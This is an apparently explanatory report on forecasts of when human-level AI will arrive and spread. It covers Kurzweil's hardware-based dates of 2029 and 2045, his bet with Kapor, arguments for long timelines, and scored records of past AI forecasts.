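Alexander separately forecasts what he calls the diffusion gap, the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. He estimates that personal computers took about twenty years to go from invaluable for most jobs to used in most of them, and AI has so far spread faster. He expects regulation to cause most of the longest delays, though he notes that it delayed Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years.

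Adding ten years to his AGI median gives 2044. The diffusion gap can therefore make a forecast of transformation a decade later than a forecast of capability, or several decades later for people who expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did.

### Who answers

In October 2022 the Metaculus median was 2040 and the tournament superforecasters' median was 2060. The tournament's test was easier because it left out robotics, so the two groups disagreed by more than the twenty years between their medians. Both groups had access to the same public evidence.

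80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people with an unusual interest in AI, and the same is true of Samotsvety. That interest could bias them towards early dates, but it could also mean they know more. Later evidence somewhat favours the second explanation. The superforecasters on the 2026 panel expect AGI in 2047, 13 years earlier than the tournament's date, although the group and the question were both different. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most.

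Company leaders have reason to give early dates, since they need to raise money and recruit staff, but they also see systems that outsiders haven't seen. In June, InternetUA's *AGI може з’явитися до 2030 року* (2026) quoted Hassabis as expecting AGI around 2030, plus or minus a year, and by October he expected it within two to three years. People with no AI product to sell now give early dates too. Most of the 111 respondents in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expect "AGI-like systems" within a few years.

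These explanations overlap, so the years each one accounts for cannot be added together. They also leave some of the disagreement unexplained. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Discussion does not always bring forecasts closer together. During the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' medians for advanced AI converged, while those of the nine AI specialists moved further apart.

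### The case for long timelines

The best-known argument for a slow transformation comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They argue that AI, like electricity or the internet, will change society profoundly but over decades, even if AI progress continues.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers first have to turn a new method into useful products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Each step can go only so fast, and a better model mainly speeds up the first. Developers of self-driving cars had to learn about rare dangers by driving, and moved into riskier conditions only as they gained experience. A hospital has good reason to be just as careful. Professionals also rely on much knowledge that nobody has written down, so passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can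 practise law. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think AGI is a useful milestone, because they doubt that reaching any particular level of ability would have sudden economic effects.

Many experts hold a similar view of the next fifteen years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in 2025 and again in 2026 how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought the effect would most likely resemble electricity's rose from 38% to 53%.

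Alexander's main reply is that sufficiently capable AI can help with its own adoption. A company that buys computers also needs an IT department, security specialists and staff training, whereas AGI could do all that work itself. This would remove many of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but it would not make a regulator decide faster or give a hospital ten years of safety records.

Other sceptics think that AI research still lacks essential ideas. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that systems trained mainly to predict text lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and a good model of the physical world, and that making them larger will not fix this. If he is right, the date depends on how many ideas are missing. Suppose researchers must find them one after another, and each takes ten years on average, with the same chance of success every year. The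 median wait is about seven years if one idea is missing and about 27 years if three are, which puts AGI in 2033 or 2053.

This year's results have weakened one version of this argument, that language models cannot produce anything truly new. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI the following year, in November 2026.

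However, mathematicians and computers can check a proof, whereas many jobs consist largely of decisions that are hard to check, and AI did worse on that kind of work in METR's November tests. A proof also does not show that a model can keep improving at a job over several months, as a new employee does. If continuous learning is one of the missing ideas, these results do not supply it, though AI that can do original mathematics might help researchers find it sooner.

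New abilities are also weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's abilities to advance faster than its use. Companies reorganising their work around AI within a few years would be stronger evidence. Alexander points out that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of personal computer makers at the same stage. That is a sign of fast adoption, but customers can spend a lot on AI while keeping the same jobs and procedures.

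### What interest rates have been taken to imply

Economists have also tried to infer a forecast from the bond market. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that if many investors expected to be much richer soon, or dead, they would save less, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. Long-term real rates were below 2% in early 2023, so the economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years.

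Low interest rates are better evidence that investors don't consider transformative AI nearly certain than that they give it little chance. In a simple textbook model, the real interest rate equals people's impatience, say 1% a year, plus the expected growth of their consumption. With growth of 2%, a thirty-year bond yields 3%. If investors were sure that growth would jump to 30% after twenty years, the yield would be about 12%. But a 50% chance of that jump raises the yield from 3% to only 5.1%, and a 10% chance raises it to 3.3%. The bond's price comes mostly from the futures without the jump, because people would be poorer in those futures and would value the repayment more.

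*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, instead examines how yields changed around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell, whereas growing expectations of explosive growth should raise them. Investors could be wrong, but a trader who thinks so has a weak incentive to correct the price, because the bet might pay off only when everyone is already rich or after humanity has died out.

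## How did Kurzweil reach 2029 and 2045, and how do his dates compare with today's medians?

Ray Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and a merger of people and machines, which he calls the Singularity, by 2045. He published the first date in 1999 and the second in 2005, and he has not changed either. For most of that time, 2029 was decades earlier than researchers' forecasts. Today, 2029 lies between the AI Futures Project's dates and the expert panel's.

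### What he predicted

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, contains predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil measures AI mainly by the Turing test, in which judges chat by text with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. He predicted that by 2019 there would be many reports of computers passing, though not under rigorous conditions. By 2029 machines would pass routinely, although people would still argue about how machine intelligence compared with their own.

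He has since stated that prediction more strongly. He told the radio programme Science Friday that he had predicted both the Turing test and AGI for 2029, "where basically a computer can do anything a human can do". In his 2024 book, AGI means matching the highest human level in every field, according to JD Supra's *Ray Kurzweil's New Book*. He has kept the same date for a harder target, since a machine could pass for an ordinary person in conversation long before it matched the best surgeons and physicists.

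Kurzweil gave the date of 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he still puts the event "around 2045" and describes people extending their brains with artificial neurons in the cloud. He uses "singularity" as a metaphor for a change too radical for present-day minds to comprehend, and does not expect the rate of progress to become infinite. The gain he predicts has shrunk from a billionfold increase in human intelligence by 2045, as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), to millions of times the brain's natural computing power in the 2024 book.

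Kurzweil still stood by his dates in September 2026, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), from the Hungarian news site ma.hu. He also expects that by 2032 medicine will add at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes, as Gefen (2026) reports in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*.

### The hardware calculation

Both dates start from Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) argues that the rate of technological growth itself grows, because each generation of technology provides better tools for designing the next and success attracts more money. Any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Kurzweil expected transistors to level off by 2019. He thought another method, probably three-dimensional circuits,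 would then take over, because computing had already changed methods four times without interrupting the trend.

His evidence was a plot of 49 calculating machines and computers from the twentieth century. The speed that $1,000 could buy had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. He fitted this formula to the data:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

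The formula gives about 2.5 billion calculations a second in 2000 and about 10^16 in 2023.

Kurzweil then estimated that a brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. For all of humanity, he multiplied this by ten billion people. By 2005 he had rounded his figure for one brain to 10^16, and Cotra later used 10^15.

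He argued that even a large error in the brain estimate would move his dates by only a few years, and his formula supports this.

| Brain estimate (calculations per second) | $1,000 buys one brain's worth | $1,000 buys all of humanity's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^15 | late 2020 | early 2047 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil, 2001) | late 2023 | 2049 |
| 2 × 10^17 | late 2026 | mid-2051 |
| 2 × 10^19 | early 2032 | mid-2055 |

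A tenfold error in Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date for one brain by about three years and the date for all of humanity by a little over two. Even if the brain were a thousand times more powerful than he thought, the date for one brain would move back by less than nine years.

### The years allowed for software

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil calls hardware necessary but not sufficient, and in 2005 he allowed several years for software to catch up. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain by around 2020, researchers to have a good model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. The German trade magazine Computerwoche lists nearly the same steps, with human-level AI in 2030.

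The date of 2029 therefore depends on a gap of about nine years between hardware and software, for which Kurzweil gave much less evidence. His argument, as reconstructed in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, is that brain scanner resolution and the size of brain databases were both doubling every year, and that working models of the brain followed soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that he never converts this into a number of years. If data doubles annually, researchers will have about a thousand times as much after a decade, but nobody knows how much they need. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly objected that the data may grow exponentially while understanding grows only linearly.

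The effect of an error in the brain estimate also depends on whether software work has to wait for cheap hardware. If researchers need nine years after the hardware becomes cheap, a brain ten times as powerful as Kurzweil thought would move his date from 2029 to 2032. The date wouldn't change if they can work on the software in the meantime and still finish it in 2029.

### From 2029 to 2045

To date the Singularity, Kurzweil compared the computing power that people would add each year with that of all human brains. He expected that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second and the world would spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computing. That spending is a billion times $1,000, so it would add at least 10^35 calculations a second of capacity each year. This is at least a billion times the roughly 10^26 that all human brains together perform.

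By the same calculation, each year's new machines would already equal humanity in the early 2030s. Kurzweil wrote that this would not be a profound enough change to count as the Singularity. AI Impacts finds it unclear why exceeding humanity a billionfold should count when equaling it does not. The choice of threshold affects the date more than the brain estimate does. If he had required a millionfold excess, his growth formula would put the Singularity about seven years earlier, around 2038.

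The sixteen years between his two dates are also hard to reconcile with his 2001 claim that a computer with human-level intelligence would "necessarily soar past it", since machines can copy skills to each other and run much faster than neurons. Forecasters who expect AI to automate AI research agree, and many of them expect superintelligence within a few years of human-level AI. Kurzweil's gap is longer partly because his Singularity requires people to merge with the machines, which he expects them to do through microscopic robots in the brain.

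### Did AI advance for his reasons?

Computing has kept getting cheaper, but more slowly than Kurzweil's formula implied. He reports in the 2024 book that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when his 2005 book came out, and he concludes that the world is on schedule for the Singularity. His 2001 formula, however, implies an increase of about 220,000 times from 2005 to 2023. The reported increase amounts to one doubling every sixteen months over those eighteen years, so growth slowed from one doubling a year when the formula had it speeding up.

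The slower pace barely affects the case for 2029 but greatly weakens the case for 2045. If the formula was right about 2005 and computing power per dollar keeps doubling every sixteen months, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, one brain's worth, around 2030. It won't buy 10^26, which the argument for 2045 requires, until about 2073. At this pace, a tenfold error in the brain estimate also makes a bigger difference, about four and a half years.

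Some critics had expected the trend to fade. The physicist Theodore Modis argued that real growth processes level off, and that what looks like the start of explosive growth may be the midpoint of an S-shaped curve. The slowdown since 2001 fits his argument, but it fits steady exponential growth at a lower rate equally well.

Cheaper hardware has also contributed less to AI progress than Kurzweil expected. When his 2005 book appeared, the economist John Quiggin identified Moore's law in a review as the key to its whole argument. He republished the review this October as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026). But the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Alexander reported amounts to about 3.4 doublings a year, and better algorithms account for about 1.6 of them. If hardware improved at the average rate in Kurzweil's figures, it accounts for about 0.75, which leaves about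 1.1 for increased spending. On this rough division, cheaper computing explains only about a fifth of the growth.

In Kurzweil's defence, his law always covered more than chips. His 2001 model includes growing expenditure, and he counted clever design as part of progress. But in his 2005 calculation, world spending on computing rises tenfold by 2030, or about 10% a year, while spending on the largest AI training runs has roughly doubled every year. This extra spending gave AI companies more computing power than cheaper chips alone would have.

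Kurzweil thought copying the brain's design was the most compelling route to AI software, but today's leading AI systems did not come from brain scans. In the same essay, he also described training very large neural networks and, once they could read, having them read all of the world's literature. That is close to how companies now build language models. He expected machines to be able to read on their own by the 2010s, and he was right that computing power would become more important.

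### His record on earlier predictions

Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019 can already be checked. In October 2010 he published *How My Predictions Are Faring*, a review of all 147 predictions for 2009 that he counted in his 1999 book. He judged 127 of them (86%) correct.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong wanted a more independent judgment. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, he divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked two groups of volunteers, recruited through different websites, to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. He later repeated the exercise with 34 assessors for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

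| Predictions for | Judged by | Statements | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | | |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Second group of volunteers | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

(The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

Much of the gap between 86% and 42% comes from how generously one reads the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and he defended this by counting each processor core as a separate computer. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* makes a similar complaint about his 2005 prediction that computers would disappear by 2010. If he meant only that people would carry small digital devices, the prediction had already come true when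 he made it.

The percentages are hard to interpret for other reasons too. Armstrong's volunteers scored "intelligent roads are in use" and "local roads are still mostly conventional" as separate predictions, so an easy statement could make up for an ambitious one. Many of the predictions depend on each other, and nobody knows how other forecasters of 1999 would have scored on the same list. Armstrong considers Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself, and suspects that most people would have done much worse at predicting 2019.

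The kinds of mistakes Kurzweil made matter more for judging his 2029 date than his overall score does. He usually expected things too early, and his predictions about virtual reality were especially poor. For example, he predicted that by 2019 people would have access to a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. One commenter on Armstrong's assessment thought that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software, including speech recognition and machine translation, which became good only shortly before the deadline. If so, his record gives more reason to doubt his forecast about ageing than his forecast about AI.

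### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stakes are $20,000, which will go to a charity of the winner's choice, and the Long Now Foundation administers the bet. The test is far stricter than the ones in most published studies. According to *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours per candidate. That makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer passes if it meets two conditions:

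- At least two of the three judges conclude that it is human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The ranking condition is demanding. Even if the judges could not tell the computer from the people, the computer would finish in the top half of the four candidates only about half the time, or slightly more often with ties. The rules require at least three such trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer has to pass. A computer that imitated people perfectly would have roughly a 90% chance of passing at least one of three trials, and little more than a 10% chance of passing all three. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third member, or their representatives, will have to settle such details.

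Kurzweil has not used a doubtful pass of the Turing test to claim that his forecast came true. When the organisers of a 2014 contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed, he rejected the claim and published a transcript to show why. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

The bet was still undecided in September 2025, when Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) showed an 85% chance that Kurzweil would win it. Forecasters on the same site were more cautious about a long test with well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. Their median date for a machine passing that test was April 2029, so they gave it only a little better than an even chance before 2030.

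Machines have since passed several easier tests. In Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time and then chose which was human. They picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time with the same instructions, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

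*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that recent passes involve a very simple version of the test, which people are bad at judging. A two-hour interview gives a judge 24 times as long to find a lapse of memory or an inconsistent life story. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), researchers ran the test in Finnish, which they had expected to make imitation harder. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. This met the study's preregistered standard for a pass, but with so few games, judges might still be right 60% of the time in a larger sample. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken conversation, human judges classified dialogues correctly 73% of the time. Kapor's test uses only text, so a weakness in speech would not hurt a machine there.

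### How other forecasts moved

Since Kurzweil's date has stayed in place, it makes a convenient fixed point for measuring how far other people's forecasts have moved.

| Forecast made | By whom, and for what | Median | Compared with 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Conference attendees, simulating every aspect of human intelligence | after 2056 | more than 27 years later |
| 2016 | AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 32 years later |
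| October 2022 | Metaculus forecasters, four-part test | 2040 | 11 years later |
| 2023 | AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence | 2047 | 18 years later |
| Spring 2026 | Expert panel, AGI if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 21 years later |
| Second half of 2026 | Metaculus forecasters, four-part test | November 2030 | about a year later |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | about two years earlier |

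In 2016, Kurzweil's date was 32 years earlier than the typical AI researcher's. The Metaculus forecast now differs from his by about a year, and the AI Futures Project expects an earlier date than he does. Kurzweil deserves some credit for choosing his date when there was much less evidence for it. But the experts on the 2026 panel still give a date two decades later than his.

Kurzweil's date also matches Metaculus's closely partly because the two define AGI differently. His present standard is closer to high-level machine intelligence or to the AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Compared with forecasts for those, 2029 is still early, though no longer extreme.

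Kurzweil's two dates are sixteen years apart, which matches the wait that AI researchers' 2023 answers implied between high-level machine intelligence and a dramatic speed-up in technology. But most forecasters who share his 2029 date for human-level AI expect a much shorter interval, so 2045 now looks late compared with their forecasts.

### How to turn "2029" into a distribution

Kurzweil has never attached a full set of probabilities to these dates. "By 2029" could mean that he thinks the chance is 55% or 95%, and the bet doesn't settle this, because anyone who thinks the chance is better than even should accept an even-money bet. A single date also doesn't show what he would expect if 2029 passed without human-level AI. He might expect it in 2031, or conclude that something was wrong with the whole theory.

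One way to fill in the rest is to put a range on the time needed for software, the least certain part of his argument. On his 2005 reasoning, hardware is cheap enough at the end of 2020 and the software takes a median of nine more years. Researchers might easily be three times as fast or three times as slow, so the 10% and 90% points would be three and 27 years. A lognormal curve, which is symmetric in multiples of the median, then gives a 10% date at the end of 2023, a median at the end of 2029 and a 90% date at the end of 2047. These ranges are guesses, and readers can substitute their own.

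The distribution also shows why a forecast date should normally move later for as long as human-level AI hasn't arrived. On this curve, it had a 32% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. If it hasn't arrived by then, that probability shifts to later dates, so the median moves to late 2033 and the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 falls from 50% to about 27%. To keep 2029 as the median, a forecaster needs other evidence, such as the recent acceleration in AI research, that is almost three times as likely if human-level AI will arrive by the end of 2029 as if it won't.

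That evidence may well exist, and many forecasters have moved their dates earlier because of it. But Kurzweil held to 2029 even before it appeared, while computing power per dollar fell behind what his formula predicted. What AI systems can now do is a better reason to adopt his date today than his original calculation, which no longer supports it very strongly.

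## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Few people have made as many dated predictions as Kurzweil. Most people who predicted when human-level AI would arrive did so once, in a book or an interview, and nobody went back to check. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 such dates. Since then, contests and expert panels have produced a better record of short-range forecasts of test scores and revenue, and most of these forecasts were too low.

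### Old dates for human-level AI

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for machines that match human cognitive abilities. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance. If someone said only that AI would exist by 2040, he used 2040, which is probably later than that person's median.

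About a third of the dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction. One cynical explanation is that a date this far off makes the predictor's work look relevant but is too late to embarrass them during their career. Fifteen of the dates had already passed without human-level AI, and those predictors had chosen waiting times similar to the others'.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical answers. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as showing whether the predictor was an expert. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by occupation.

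| Predictors | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removes duplicates and doubtful entries, which leaves 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The groups therefore differ, though each is small. If the current Metaculus median of 2030 is about right, the AGI researchers will have been closer. Their earlier date might still reflect wishful thinking, since people who work on AGI presumably think it achievable.

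People who volunteer a date in public also tend to name one about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. All six public predictions from before 1980 put AI less than thirty years away. Most of the audience Donald Michie polled in 1972 expected it to take at least fifty years, and they were right. The field's early reputation for overconfidence may therefore be due in good part to the few people whose predictions made headlines.

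The Maes–Garreau law, a popular claim that Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine formulated in 2007, holds that people expect a welcome technology to arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. In the 1990s, Pattie Maes of MIT had noticed that several of her colleagues expected mind uploading to become possible at about the time they turned seventy.

The larger dataset does not support the law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the law held, a thirty-year-old would expect to wait about fifty years for AI and a seventy-year-old about ten, so age and waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017).

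The claim that forecasters habitually say "about twenty years" has better support, but that habit doesn't explain today's forecasts well. Sarma and colleagues note that the 2023 survey's date of 2047 for HLMI still falls in the usual window, but the wait implied by successive surveys fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Researchers who always answered "twenty years" would have said 2036 in 2016. The AI Futures Project and Metaculus now forecast waits far shorter than twenty years.

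### Recent forecasts of test scores and revenue

Forecasts can be scored properly when their questions resolve within a year or two. The first forecast in the table below comes from a contest that machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran with professional forecasters (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). The forecasts for 2025 are medians from a survey of 421 people interested in AI, which Epoch AI helped score. The forecasts for 2026 come from Todd, who published a review of 18 months of forecasts in October.

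| What the forecast was about | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics), June 2022 | 12.7% | about 50% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
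| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd's forecast) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 (Todd's forecast) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd made his two forecasts in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of the expert panel he had joined. He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he had assumed a pace about halfway between the new trend and the old one. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 10% to 20% takes the same time as going from 2% to 4%.

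Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

Experts also came closer than superforecasters on AI questions in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the tournament's first 38 resolved questions. On four AI questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

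These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Experts don't always do better on AI. In Steinhardt's contest for 2023, they underestimated progress by more than the forecasters did.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The expert panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon show how much accuracy depends on choosing the right trend. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026. Less than three weeks later, METR's new figure exceeded the public's year-end forecast of 3 hours and nearly reached the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours.

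Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, METR's long-run average. A doubling time of four months, closer to the recent pace, would have given about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six.

The statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). By July 2026 the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own test, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

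### Mathematics

The most striking miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. If the chance of success is constant from year to year, that median implies about a 4% chance of success by September 2026.

AI produced mathematical results in quick succession in 2026. In July it helped settle the Jacobian conjecture, a famous old problem in algebra. Roytburg (2026) reported the result and mathematicians' unease in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it released 372 papers on open problems, which Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. On 20 November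 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026).

Other forecasters had done better than the survey, but few expected this so soon. In 2025 the top quarter of the expert panel gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, while the bottom quarter gave 30% or less (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

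Mathematicians were surprised too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says one of OpenAI's October results was something he had considered "complete science fiction". Just that summer, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* had described the remaining Millennium problems as no closer to being solved by AI than by humans.

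Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis in 2012 to illustrate why AI is hard to forecast. They argued that people are fairly good at predicting work that mainly takes effort and money, but poor at predicting work that requires new ideas. If more computing power can now produce some of those ideas, progress in part of mathematics has become easier to predict. Forecasters who assumed that new ideas would stay scarce had no reason to expect this change.

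A question's wording still affects which forecasters get credit. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which had a median of December 2035 from only 17 forecasters, requires an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together, according to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026). That solution might therefore not meet Metaculus' criteria, although it would satisfy the panel's looser question.

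### Forecasts that came too early

Many well-known forecasts, by contrast, were too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1988 Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) collects these and others. It deliberately leaves out successes, so it shows that experts can be badly overconfident but not how often they are.

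Several recent dates have also passed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by September and marked four as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years.
- Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
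- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The one success was Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

The ledger's score of one in five sounds much worse than Todd's verdict that company leaders were only slightly early. This is partly because a prediction that comes true six months late is a miss in the ledger, while Todd counts it as nearly right. The ledger also includes only the most prominent claims, which are probably bolder than average.

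Musk's forecasts are harder to excuse as slight delays. In April 2024 he expected AI to surpass any individual human within about twenty months. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, sixteen months away. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) treats the second forecast as the first with a later date, and says Musk did not respond to his offers of a million-dollar bet on either one.

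Hinton was wrong about employment as well as technology. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. Even where AI reads scans well, hospitals may want more radiologists if demand for scans grows or if the rest of the job still requires a person.

Todd and most of the panel expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth by now, and they were right. But respondents to the survey scored by Epoch AI overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

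But forecasters have underestimated some of AI's effects as well as its abilities. Revenue is an effect on the real economy, and their forecasts of it were too low year after year. Even *AI 2027*, whose timetable for AI's abilities proved too fast, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

### Does a good short-range record carry over to AGI?

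Forecasters can learn from benchmark questions because they soon find out the answers and regularly face similar questions. Armstrong and Sotala list quick feedback and repetition among the conditions under which experts perform well. People forecasting the arrival of transformative AI have neither, since they are predicting a single event that may be decades away.

The survey scored by Epoch AI allows a rough test of whether skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting when HLMI will arrive. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 had predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later. The two groups scored about equally well overall, with those who expected HLMI later doing slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

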